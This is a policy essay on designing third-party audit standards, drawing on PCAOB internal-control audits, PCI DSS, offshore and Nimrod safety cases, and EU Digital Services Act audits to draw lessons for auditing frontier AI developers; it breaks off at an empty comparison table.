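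Liability is a weak deterrent if a court can act only after a disaster. Suppose an auditor saves $600,000 by doing a token audit, and 1% of token audits lead to harm that someone can trace to the auditor, which then pays $50 million. The expected cost is $500,000, less than the auditor saves. The auditor also may not have $50 million, and its contract may cap what it owes. If the cap is $1 million, the chance of paying has to exceed 60% before the expected cost outweighs the savings. A regulator can make the penalty more likely by fining an auditor for a conclusion its work does not support, even if no one has been harmed.

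Very large penalties can also reduce the number of auditors. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and its audit business had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. The collapse left large American companies with four big audit firms to choose from instead of five. When few auditors are qualified, a regulator may hesitate to close one, and an auditor that expects this has less reason to fear penalties.

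Paying auditors from a pool removes their fear of losing a client. In the earlier example, this means thorough work becomes worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is 12%, instead of 18%. The threshold doesn't fall further because an auditor on a flat fee still keeps whatever it saves by doing less. The fee also has to be high enough. If the people who run the pool pay $500,000 for an audit that takes $800,000 of work, they will attract auditors who plan to do less. And if developers control the pool through an industry body, auditors may still avoid upsetting them.

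### Few auditors and secret evidence

In the second year of the Gujarat trial, 34 audit firms worked on the participating plants. Frontier AI has far fewer auditors, which makes random assignment less useful and makes it harder to find a second auditor to repeat the first one's work. The second auditor will often be a competitor of the first, so it might exaggerate faults to win business. It might also overlook faults, because in a small field every auditor expects to be reviewed in turn. A university or government laboratory that does not sell audits could do the checking instead, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

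Brundage and colleagues suggest letting organisations form consortia when none has all the necessary skills. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors. Such rules can exclude many of the people who understand the systems best, depending on how they are written.

Suppose 100 people outside six developers are qualified to audit them. Forty of these people recently left a job at one developer or another, and another 30 consult for one. A rule that bars all 70 from auditing any developer leaves 30 people for the whole industry. If the rule bars them only from auditing the developer they have worked for, and they are spread evenly, each developer still has about 88 people to choose from. Under the narrower rule, though, a developer may object to showing its secrets to a rival's former employee.

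Secrecy makes it harder to check an audit, because each extra person with access could leak the model's weights or a dangerous test result. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A second team could check the audit there too, if the contract grants access from the start. Otherwise the developer could block the check by refusing to let the second team in.

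Back-checks may be easier in AI than in Gujarat in one respect. A developer can preserve the tested model with its safeguards and tools so that a second team can run the same tests, whereas a checker cannot measure last week's smoke. The model's answers will still vary between runs, so the checker should compare rates over many attempts. If the auditor reports that a model refused 95 of 100 dangerous requests, chance could easily explain a checker's count of 92, but almost certainly not a count of 70.

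Some checks on an audit don't need access to confidential material. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, while the back-checks came unannounced. A checker could likewise open ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer and see whether the public product behaves like the version the auditor tested. For the confidential part of the audit, the developer's systems can log every document the auditor opens and every test it runs. The standard should require a third party to keep a copy of that log, since the developer or the auditor might want to change it.

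Re-performance can show that the auditor did the work, but a developer that deceived the first team may also deceive the second. The highest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe would rule out significant deception by the developer, but they do not think it is feasible yet.

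## Loosening a rigid standard: US audits of internal controls since 2004

American regulators concluded in 2005 that auditors of companies' internal controls were spending long hours on the wrong things, and in 2007 they loosened the standard. By 2010 their inspectors were finding audits with too little evidence behind them. The law and the largest audit firms stayed the same, which makes this a useful before-and-after case, although a financial crisis came in between.

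### Auditing a company's own checks

Internal controls are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. A manufacturer, for example, might let a clerk pay a supplier only after matching the invoice with the order and the delivery record. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires listed companies to assess their controls every year, and requires the auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion on the controls. The auditors look for material weaknesses, which are flaws that could plausibly let a large error into the accounts.

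The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Its inspectors kept finding faults at BF Borgers. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and must approve its standards.

The same firm audits the controls and the accounts, and the two jobs affect each other. If the auditor finds that the controls over payments work, it can check fewer payments. A mistake about the controls can therefore weaken the audit of the accounts too.

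### What the 2004 standard required

An appendix to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* explains why the board wanted firm instructions. Accounting scandals had destroyed investors' confidence, an expert panel had called for "clear, concise and definitive imperatives", and international regulators had warned against wording that might encourage shortcuts. Companies objected to the likely cost. Some suggested that auditors could use a risk analysis to choose a few controls to test. The board refused because it thought investors would expect auditors to test the controls thoroughly.

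The standard, whose full text appears in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), required auditors to gather evidence every year about the controls over every significant account. An account could be significant because of its size alone. For example, auditors had to include a company's buildings and equipment if the sums were large, even though these might change little and carry a low risk of error.

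The auditor also had to do a walkthrough for each major type of transaction, following at least one transaction from its start until it reached the accounts. A retailer with shops and a website might need a walkthrough for each kind of sale. Auditors had to do the walkthroughs themselves. Their own tests also had to supply the principal evidence for the opinion, which limited how far they could rely on tests by the company's staff.

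The standard left other things open, including how many transactions to test.

### How the work became mechanical

The first audits were expensive. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) cites a survey of 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion. Complying with the new requirements cost them an average of $4.36 million in the first year and took nearly 27,000 hours, about a year's work for 13 people. The cost was less than 0.1% of revenue for companies of that size, but smaller companies had to spread the fixed part of it over less revenue.

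Companies got some benefit from the spending. In another survey that the policy statement cites, 79% of 222 financial executives said their controls were stronger as a result. The PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals* credits the process with helping companies find and correct thousands of flaws.

But the PCAOB concluded that costs were too high and that some auditors were using the same checklist for every client. Junior staff spent "endless hours" testing routine controls, which did little to find serious weaknesses. Later that year, the PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) found that auditors had not adjusted their testing to the risk in most of the audits PCAOB inspectors reviewed. Some tested low-risk areas more than they needed to and high-risk areas too little.

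Testing every area equally can take more time and find fewer problems. Suppose a company has ten areas to audit. Two are risky and need 250 hours each, while the other eight need 50 hours each, so a well-planned audit takes 900 hours. An auditor who spends 100 hours on every area takes 1,000 hours in total but does less than half the necessary work on the two areas most likely to contain a serious problem.

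During walkthroughs, many auditors switched to a different transaction partway through, often at the points where errors were most likely, and some then failed to examine those points properly. Others did not ask staff enough probing questions. Nine audit firms had agreed on a framework for judging how serious a flaw was. It made their decisions more consistent, but the PCAOB thought its numerical thresholds had led some auditors to stop using their judgement.

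The standard's wording was only partly to blame. An early draft sorted controls into three categories by how far an auditor could rely on other people's tests. The PCAOB dropped the categories from the final version, but most audit firms kept them in their methods and so followed a stricter rule than the one in force. The firms were also short of trained staff and time, and many companies finished their own assessments late.

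A drafter who hears that a standard is too rigid should find out where the rigidity comes from. Deleting a requirement will not help if auditors are following a checklist that their own firm wrote.

### What changed in 2007

The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) replaced the earlier standard for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. The SEC (2007) approved it unanimously, hoping for more accurate accounts at lower cost.

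The auditor now starts with the accounts as a whole and asks where a large error or fraud could arise. It next looks at company-wide checks, such as the directors' oversight and the year-end process for closing the accounts, and then at individual accounts and how each could be wrong. It chooses which controls to test only after these steps, and the evidence it needs for each control depends on the risk.

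The auditor's work also depends on how complex the company is. A small company may have too few people to have one person order goods and another pay for them, so a senior manager might review every payment instead. The auditor can test whether that review works, without insisting on the procedures of a larger company.

The PCAOB stopped requiring a walkthrough for every major type of transaction because it believed the requirement had sometimes drawn attention away from its purpose. Auditors still had to understand how transactions reached the accounts and where errors could enter, but they could use other methods. The board also removed a proposed instruction to identify the major types of transaction because it feared this would encourage a "checklist approach". It dropped the rule that the auditor's own work must provide the principal evidence, so auditors could rely more on tests by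 competent and objective company staff, especially where the risk was low.

The current version, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, keeps some firm rules. Asking employees whether a control works is never enough to show that it does. The auditor must evaluate the year-end process in every audit, and should vary its tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

### One control under both standards

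The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* includes a worked example in which a clerk matches invoices before paying suppliers. The auditor picks 25 payments made between January and September and looks for the clerk's initials on each invoice. Because the clerk might have initialled an invoice without reading it, the auditor also repeats the match, comparing each invoice with the order and delivery record and checking the arithmetic. Near the end of the year, the auditor asks whether the control is still operating and follows one December payment through the system.

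If one payment fails, the auditor looks for the cause and tests more. If another fails, it concludes that the control does not work.

The table compares the decisions an auditor would make about this control. The sample sizes in the last column are invented.

| Decision | 2004 standard | 2007 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to test controls over payments | Yes, every year, if payments are a significant account | Yes, if a large error is plausible, but a precise company-wide check may make it unnecessary to test the clerk's work |
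| How to learn the process | Follow at least one payment from start to finish | Follow a payment or use another method that gives the same understanding |
| How many payments to test | Enough for a high level of assurance, such as 25 | Perhaps 10 if the risk is low, or 40 if the company has a new payment system |
| Whose tests count | The auditor's own work must be the principal evidence for the overall opinion | Competent, objective company staff can do more of the low-risk testing |
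| What to do next year | Gather enough evidence again | Possibly test less, if last year's results were good and nothing has changed |

The 25 payments were an illustration, and an auditor could reasonably test the same number under either standard. But if the clerk had wrongly approved 10% of payments, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time, while a sample of 10 would do so only about 65% of the time. The smaller sample makes sense if another control would catch a serious error, so the auditor has to judge that control correctly.

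Suppose the manufacturer budgets $80 million a month for suppliers, and its finance director investigates any difference of more than 10%, or $8 million. The auditor sees the director's signature on every monthly report and decides the clerk's work needs little testing. But the auditor considers a $5 million error large enough to mislead investors. Someone could submit $6 million of false invoices in one month without triggering an investigation.

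This auditor misapplied the 2007 standard, which lets a company-wide check replace other tests only if it is precise enough to catch a large error. The signature shows that the review took place, but the auditor also needed to find out how big a difference had to be before the director would investigate it.

### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB's *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) covers 309 audits by eight large firms, mostly for financial years ending in 2009. The 2011 figures in the table were provisional when the board published them.

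| Finding | 2010 inspections | 2011 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence for the opinion on controls | 46 of 309 audits (15%) | About 22% of audits |
| Share of those that also had too little evidence for the opinion on the accounts | 39 of 46 (85%) | About 82% |
| Lesser faults in the audit of controls | Another 50 of 309 audits (16%) | Another 20% |

PCAOB member Jeanette Franzel called the numbers "just too high", according to Financial Planning's *Accounting Board Report Highlights Audit Deficiencies*. The overlap between the two kinds of opinion shows how a mistake about controls can spread to the audit of the accounts. Auditors had reduced their checks on the accounts because they relied on controls they had not tested properly.

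One of the most common faults was that auditors did not adequately test managers' reviews, such as monthly comparisons of results with the budget. They also relied on computer-generated reports without checking the data, and on tests from earlier in the year without enough evidence that the controls still worked in December. Of the 46 audits with unsupported opinions, 32 had at least two of the six most common faults.

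When an opinion was unsupported, the auditor had not done enough work to justify it, but the company's controls may still have been good and its accounts accurate. The PCAOB tends to inspect audits it considers risky, so the share of unsupported opinions among all audits was probably lower than 15%.

### Did the looser standard cause the shortfalls?

Some of the evidence supports this. The PCAOB lists misuse of the top-down approach among the likely causes, and auditors could hardly have made that mistake if the standard had specified exactly which controls to test. While the board was drafting the new standard, a few people warned that requiring fewer walkthroughs would lower audit quality.

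But the inspectors generally traced the faults to individual teams that had not followed their own firm's methods. Those teams had done less than the looser standard required. The share of unsupported opinions also rose from 15% to 22% between two years of inspections under the same standard, so the standard's wording alone cannot explain the increase. Auditors may have needed a few years to learn how much work they could drop, or something else may have changed.

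The financial crisis is an obvious possible explanation. The PCAOB names staff losses and heavier workloads at audit firms as possible causes. The crisis also made some accounts harder to audit, and two of the four areas where auditors most often failed to test the right controls were the values of financial investments and of pension funds' assets. The PCAOB (2010) announced that its inspectors would keep focusing on risks from the crisis, so they may have been looking where faults were most likely.

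Another possibility is that the inspectors were finding old problems. Under the 2004 standard, auditors who found a flaw sometimes accepted senior managers' general oversight as a remedy, even when it was too imprecise to catch the resulting errors. This closely resembles the later failure to test managers' reviews. Auditors had also neglected some high-risk areas before 2007. The 2005 report describes these problems but doesn't count the audits with unsupported opinions, so readers can't tell from it whether such audits became more common.

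The PCAOB reported fewer serious faults in the audits by smaller audit firms that it inspected from 2007 to 2010 than in those it inspected from 2004 to 2006. This rough comparison counts against a general decline in audit quality after 2007, but it is weak evidence about the new standard because many of these firms' clients were too small to need an audit of their controls.

A third explanation is that auditors who fear criticism from inspectors may collect whatever documents the inspector asked for last time, which would bring back box-ticking even though the standard no longer requires it. The PCAOB saw this danger in 2005 and promised that its inspectors would look at how auditors handled risk, not just check forms. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. In 2007, experts told Compliance Week that the new standard would not end excessive auditing overnight, because it did nothing to reduce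 auditors' fear of liability.

The figures for 2010 and 2011 cannot be used to test this explanation, because they measure missing evidence, not unnecessary work. An audit can have both faults, with a thick file on routine payments and almost nothing on a pension fund. To test the explanation, an inspector would have to compare the hours spent on each area with its risk, and ask which tests the auditor would have dropped if nobody were going to inspect the file.

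Most likely, the problems began before 2007, the looser standard made some of them easier to commit, and the crisis made them worse. The evidence doesn't show how much the standard and the crisis each contributed.

### Costs and the PCAOB's position today

Judging whether the 2007 standard saved money is also difficult, because costs were likely to fall anyway as companies gained experience. In the first year, companies had paid to document controls that nobody had written down before. A 2005 survey for the largest audit firms forecast a 46% fall in total compliance costs in the second year, while the old standard was still in force.

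The 2007 standard is still in force as AS 2201, and an amendment to it takes effect on 15 December 2026. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the final law left this out. The inspection figures for 2010 and 2011 cover audits from over 15 years ago, so they don't show how well auditors work now.

### What a drafter can take from the case

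The American experience gives drafters good reason to require the purpose of a step rather than the step itself when auditors are performing the step without achieving its purpose, as they were with some walkthroughs. It doesn't show that auditors will then do enough work. The PCAOB could inspect and penalise auditors throughout, and its inspectors still found unsupported opinions in about one audit in seven.

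It would be much easier to tell whether the change helped if inspectors had counted unsupported opinions the same way before and after. With about 300 audits in each period, a rise in the share with unsupported opinions from 15% to 21% would have been unlikely to occur by chance. Frontier AI will have far fewer audits. With 30 in each period, the share would have to rise from 15% to about 38% to be equally convincing.

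An AI regulator therefore could not wait for inspection results to show whether a looser standard was working. Before adopting it, the regulator could have two teams audit the same developer, one under each standard, and compare which faults they found and how long they took. A few such trials could show whether the team with more freedom used it to examine the largest risks or simply did less work, though they would not give a reliable failure rate.

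## Combining fixed and open requirements: payment cards, safety cases and online platforms

The PCAOB used Auditing Standard No. 5 to loosen a single standard that applied to every auditor. A drafter can also keep some parts of a standard strict and leave others open. Payment-card companies, Britain's offshore oil industry and the European Union have each done this differently.

### Payment cards: two routes to the same objective

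The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) lists controls for protecting the card numbers that businesses handle when they accept payment cards, such as encryption and limits on who can log in. The large card companies founded the council. They and the banks that process card payments decide which businesses must follow the standard and which need an auditor. Many smaller businesses assess themselves with a questionnaire.

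Since version 4 came out in 2022, a company has been able to meet most requirements in two ways. Under the "defined approach", the company installs the listed control and the auditor runs the listed tests. Under the "customized approach", the company meets the requirement's stated objective in its own way, and the auditor has to design the tests. A company can choose between the two for each requirement, and even for each system.

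The second route has more steps:

1. The company describes its control in writing and explains how the control meets the objective.
2. It analyses the risks to show that the control protects card data at least as well as the listed one would. Senior managers approve the documents, and the company repeats the analysis at least once a year.
3. It tests the control and records what it tested, how, when and with what result.
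4. It monitors the control and keeps evidence that it still works.
5. The auditor reviews all this evidence, designs tests for that particular control and runs them.
6. The auditor reports whether the control meets the objective.

The company therefore has to prove that its control is good enough. On the first route it only has to prove that it implemented the listed control, because the council has already judged that control adequate.

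A business that fills in the self-assessment questionnaire cannot use the second route unless a qualified assessor carries out a full assessment. Some requirements have no stated objective, so everyone they apply to has to meet them as written, including one for a method of promptly spotting patterns of attack. The standard allows a trained assessor from the company's own staff, but card companies and banks can insist on an outside auditor. They can also restrict use of the second route.

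An auditor who helped design or install a control may not write its tests, assess it or help anyone else assess it. But the company and its auditor are also expected to agree that the control fully meets the objective. Discussing the control early keeps the company from building something the auditor will reject. The company also learns the auditor's view, which is useful if it is looking for an auditor who will approve the control.

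Version 4 also allows a company to use a "compensating control" if a genuine technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a listed requirement. The control must go beyond what the standard already requires of the company. For example, a company that sends passwords unencrypted cannot compensate by locking accounts after several wrong guesses, because the standard already requires lockouts and they do not stop anyone from intercepting a password. A company also cannot use a compensating control to make up for a check it forgot to do six months ago.

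On both routes, the auditor decides how many items to sample, but it must choose them without the company's influence and pick different ones each year. Earlier versions mentioned sampling in only some tests. The council deleted those mentions because readers might have thought sampling was compulsory in those tests and forbidden in the others.

### One card requirement, met both ways

Under Requirement 3.4.2, a company must have technical controls that stop staff who access its systems remotely from copying or moving card numbers, unless they have written authorisation and a defined business need.

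On the first route, the company might switch off copying, printing and file transfer for everyone not on an approved list. The auditor reads the policy and the list, checks the settings, and interviews or watches some staff.

*More Flexibility, More Security* (2026), by the security firm usd, describes a client that took the second route. The objective was to stop unauthorised people from copying or moving card numbers through remote access. The client built a system that organised and documented remote access and controlled it through set approvals. The auditors reviewed the client's description of its controls, its risk analysis and evidence such as reports of simulated attacks. They then wrote their own tests and assessed each control.

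One auditor gave technical support and a second carried out the audit, and both seem to have worked for usd. This keeps people from auditing their own work, but usd still has a reason to approve a control that it was paid to advise on. The firm sells this kind of help and gives no costs or test results, so its account is better evidence of how the route works than of how well it protects cards.

Whether a control passes depends heavily on which tests the auditor runs. Suppose a company leaves copying switched on but installs a filter that blocks any 16-digit card number. An auditor who tries only plain numbers would pass it. A careful auditor would also try numbers with spaces, numbers split in two, and screenshots. If a screenshot gets through, the control fails the objective, even though the filter works exactly as the company described.

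### Why few companies take the second route

Few companies seem to use the customized approach. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Community Meeting Workshop Summary* (2025) reports limited use "due to complexity" but gives no percentage. In June 2026 the council published more guidance and worked examples. Its announcement, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, acknowledged that companies often misunderstood both options and repeated that the customized approach is for organisations with strong risk management.

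Cost may also discourage companies from using their own control in place of the listed one. Suppose the listed control would cost $500,000 to install, and a company already has one that works as well. If the extra documents and tests for its own control cost $80,000 a year, keeping it becomes more expensive after a little over six years. Keeping it makes most sense when the listed control is very expensive or would damage the business.

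The second route can help a few unusual companies without weakening the rule for everyone else, so low uptake does not mean it has failed. But most companies still work from the list. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) covers companies that were checked under the previous version several months before their annual audit. Fewer than half had kept all their controls in place. Many had taken what Verizon calls a "fire and forget" approach, installing a control and then paying little attention to whether it worked. Verizon, which sells security assessments, thought it was too early to say whether version 4 would do better.

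A pass can also be out of date within weeks. The American retailer Target said it had been certified under an earlier version of the standard in September 2013. That November, thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million cards from its systems.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Under PCI DSS, a company has to justify its own control only if it chooses not to use the listed one, while offshore oil operators in Britain have to argue that the whole platform is safe.

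On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha took a safety valve off a spare pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The main pump stopped that night, and the night crew, who did not know the valve was missing, started the spare. Gas escaped around the plate and exploded, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. The platform's operator, Occidental, had a system of written permits to keep people from using equipment under maintenance, but staff often did not follow it. A government inspector visited in June 1988 and did not discover this. Cullen found such inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe.

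The rules at the time specified in detail what equipment operators had to carry. Cullen thought that many of them imposed solutions where they should have set objectives, that some had fallen behind the technology, and that operators might put compliance ahead of safety. He recommended that each operator submit a safety case, with evidence that it had found the major dangers on its platform and controlled them. Most regulations would then set goals. Cullen still thought some detailed rules were necessary, and he wanted every safety case to show that workers would have a temporary refuge from fire and smoke.

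The government accepted all 106 recommendations. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). From late 1995, nobody could run an existing platform unless the HSE had accepted its safety case. The operator has the burden of proof, and the HSE can keep the platform shut until it accepts the case.

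The main test is whether the operator has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In British law, this means it must take a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a fire wall costs £2 million and would halve the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 50 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over 20 years the wall would save half a life on average, at £4 million per life. If the operator instead estimates the original chance at 1 in 4,000, halving it costs £16 million per life, and the wall looks much easier to reject. The operator supplies the estimate, so the regulator needs enough expertise to challenge it.

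Britain has had no offshore explosion on that scale since. This is weaker evidence for the new rules than it sounds, because such disasters were already rare. If one would have happened every 25 years on average under the old rules, there would still be a 24% chance of going 36 years without one. The HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that operators varied widely in how well they maintained safety-critical equipment, so an accepted safety case did not guarantee that the equipment it described worked.

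### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

The Ministry of Defence also adopted safety cases, including for aircraft that had been flying for decades. One was the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had used since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked and caught fire on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry.

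BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, and a Ministry of Defence team had written the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. It cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's inquiry took about 20 months. Its report, the Nimrod Review (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

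The work consisted largely of listing hazards, deciding how serious each was and showing that someone had dealt with it. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's main figures. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipes. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly.

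The Review found that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. With 40% of the hazards open, an adviser who checked ten at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that was open. The ministry's team then classed the fire risk as tolerable. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which, according to the Review, should have been a "wake up call".

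These organisations could write the safety case in whatever form suited the aircraft, but they still treated it as a document to finish and file. The Review traced this partly to a belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for so long, which led people to look for evidence that confirmed it. The ministry's team was also under pressure to save money on the aircraft while being responsible for its safety. Unlike an offshore operator, which has to persuade a separate regulator, the team had to persuade only itself, and the adviser helping it did not check the work.

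The Review made recommendations in eight areas:

- principles for managing military air safety, namely leadership, independence, people and simplicity
- a new system for overseeing airworthiness, under an independent authority
- safety cases
- ageing aircraft
- personnel
- relations with industry
- procurement
- safety culture

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" meant that the people who flew and maintained an aircraft should help write its case, which outside contractors had often produced without them. The Review also criticised audits that examined only the process behind a safety case. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

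These recommendations deal with most of what went wrong, but a short document can be written as carelessly as a long one. If safety cases are used for AI, as some people propose, the audit standard should therefore also require the reviewer to record which evidence they checked and list every unresolved hazard. It should also require someone with the power to withhold approval to read that list.

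### Online platforms: fixed reports and open benchmarks

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These larger services, which include Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Amazon and Wikipedia, must each pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

The law and a more detailed regulation from the European Commission fix much of the process. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, follow a standard report template and label their conclusion on each duty "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If they cannot get enough evidence, they can decline to give a conclusion. The platform must publish the report and its response to the auditor's recommendations.

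Many of the duties are open. Platforms have to handle complaints in a "timely" way and suspend users who "frequently" post illegal material. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections. The auditor needs enough evidence to support its conclusion, but the platform can supply the benchmark. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Daniel Holznagel reports that Facebook defined "timely" as within 72 hours and "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours.

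The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Three of the four largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, audited 17 of them. FTI Consulting audited X, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Many of the big firms already did business with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

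KPMG's Dutch firm compared the reports in *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and published a second comparison, *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | First round (19 reports) | Second round (23 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
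| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Readers learn little about a platform from the overall opinion, because one negative conclusion is normally enough to make the whole opinion negative. If an audit covers 80 duties and each has a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, independently of the others, more than 99% of reports would be negative overall. A standard that combines many verdicts into one should distinguish a platform that missed a deadline from a platform that ignored a serious risk.

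The fall from 11% to 6% probably reflects some real improvement, but the percentages leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If 10 of a platform's 100 duties deserve a negative conclusion and the auditor declines to judge 5 of those 10, the share of negatives falls to about 5%, although the platform has not changed. The second round also included four platforms that had not been audited before.

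### Different verdicts on the same duty

Article 21 gives users a right to take disputes with a platform to an approved outside body. During the first audits, the Commission had not yet published its list of approved bodies. Zalando's auditor declined to give a conclusion because it had nothing to test. Some auditors left the duty out of the audit, and others gave a positive conclusion because the platform had prepared as far as it could. Each choice is defensible, but a reader comparing the reports could mistake the auditors' choices for differences between the platforms.

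Auditors agreed more when a duty was easy to check. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), John Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports on Articles 34 and 35. Platforms must keep the documents behind their risk assessments, and every auditor except X's gave a positive conclusion on this duty. X's auditor, FTI, reached no conclusion because it could not confirm that X had kept the documents, or had even produced them.

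Most auditors checked compliance with the open-ended duty to assess risks by looking at whether the platform had a documented process. A platform must also assess, before launch, any new feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but they did not name a feature that should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

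Auditors gave negative conclusions more readily on more concrete duties. In the second round, Article 16(5) received the most negative conclusions, in 43% of reports. It requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. This matches Nelson's survey of accountants, in which auditors stood up to clients more often when they could cite a precise rule.

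### When auditors declined to conclude

In the first round, auditors declined to reach a conclusion on several duties for nine of the 19 platforms, mainly because the Commission was already investigating some of those platforms. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's.

An industry group, the European Contact Group, had advised auditors to do this in many cases, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis in the law for skipping these duties, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. His view is stronger, because somebody else may always hold evidence that an auditor has not seen. An auditor could report what it found and state that an investigation might change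 its conclusions.

FTI did reach conclusions on the duties for which X was under investigation, and some were negative. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from data but did not produce it. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

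X then hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group and reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the other platforms in the original 19, only AliExpress changed auditors. X's switch looks like opinion shopping, and X could have predicted what BDO would do from the group's published advice. But companies also change auditors over cost or service, so the switch does not prove X's motive.

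KPMG found that all the conclusions on individual duties in X's second-round audit were positive or positive with comments, yet the overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

### What critics and auditors said

A Commission official called the first round largely a success and said that auditors had worked "diligently" (Bertuzzi, 2024). The official added that many companies were already correcting problems. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied all 19 reports and found significant problems with how auditors had verified the platforms' transparency practices.

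Holznagel mainly criticizes auditors for not interpreting the law. For Facebook, EY copied the text of each duty into the report as its criteria and added any definition the company had. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give legal interpretations. So if Facebook decides that 72 hours is timely, the audit can show that Facebook usually answers within 72 hours, but not that 72 hours is soon enough. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid this in AI by letting auditors define their own measures instead of checking only the company's.

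KPMG, which audited some of the platforms, also criticized the benchmarks, saying many were too ambiguous to test. It recommends that platforms write clearer benchmarks and keep better records. This would make audits more consistent, but the platforms would still decide how demanding the benchmarks are.

Holznagel also thought that auditors tested too little. EY described inspecting one submission to check that people who report illegal content get a receipt. If 5% of reports got no receipt, a single check would miss the problem 95% of the time. One check can be enough for an automatic process if the auditor has confirmed that the software treats every case alike, and PCI DSS makes an exception for this. EY described the receipt as automatic, but Holznagel found EY's account too abstract to show which forms or types of user it had tested.

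Auditors were most cautious about algorithms. EY, KPMG and Deloitte said they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithmic systems. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently or as intended. The recommendation system determines what most users see, so a reader could easily think a positive audit conclusion covers more than it does.

Holznagel thought FTI's audit of X was better because FTI explained some of its tests, such as the readability scores it used to judge whether X's terms were clear. But KPMG noted that the audits of X and Wikipedia, unlike the other 17, did not follow the accountants' rulebook, ISAE 3000. KPMG could not tell what standard supported their claim to reasonable assurance. Following an established rulebook made the reports easier to compare but did not make the auditors more willing to criticise.

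### When the proof falls short

Open requirements work better when an unconvincing argument has a clear consequence. Under the payment card standard, a company that cannot justify its own control can go back to the listed one, so the auditor can reject the control and still leave the company a way to comply. An offshore operator cannot run its installation without an accepted safety case. An online platform with a negative audit must publish it and explain why it rejects any recommendation, but it can be penalized only after a separate investigation by the European Commission. The Commission issued its first fine in December 2025, charging X €120 million for breaching transparency duties it had been investigating since 2023.

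| Design | What is fixed | What is open | Who has to prove what | Most exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
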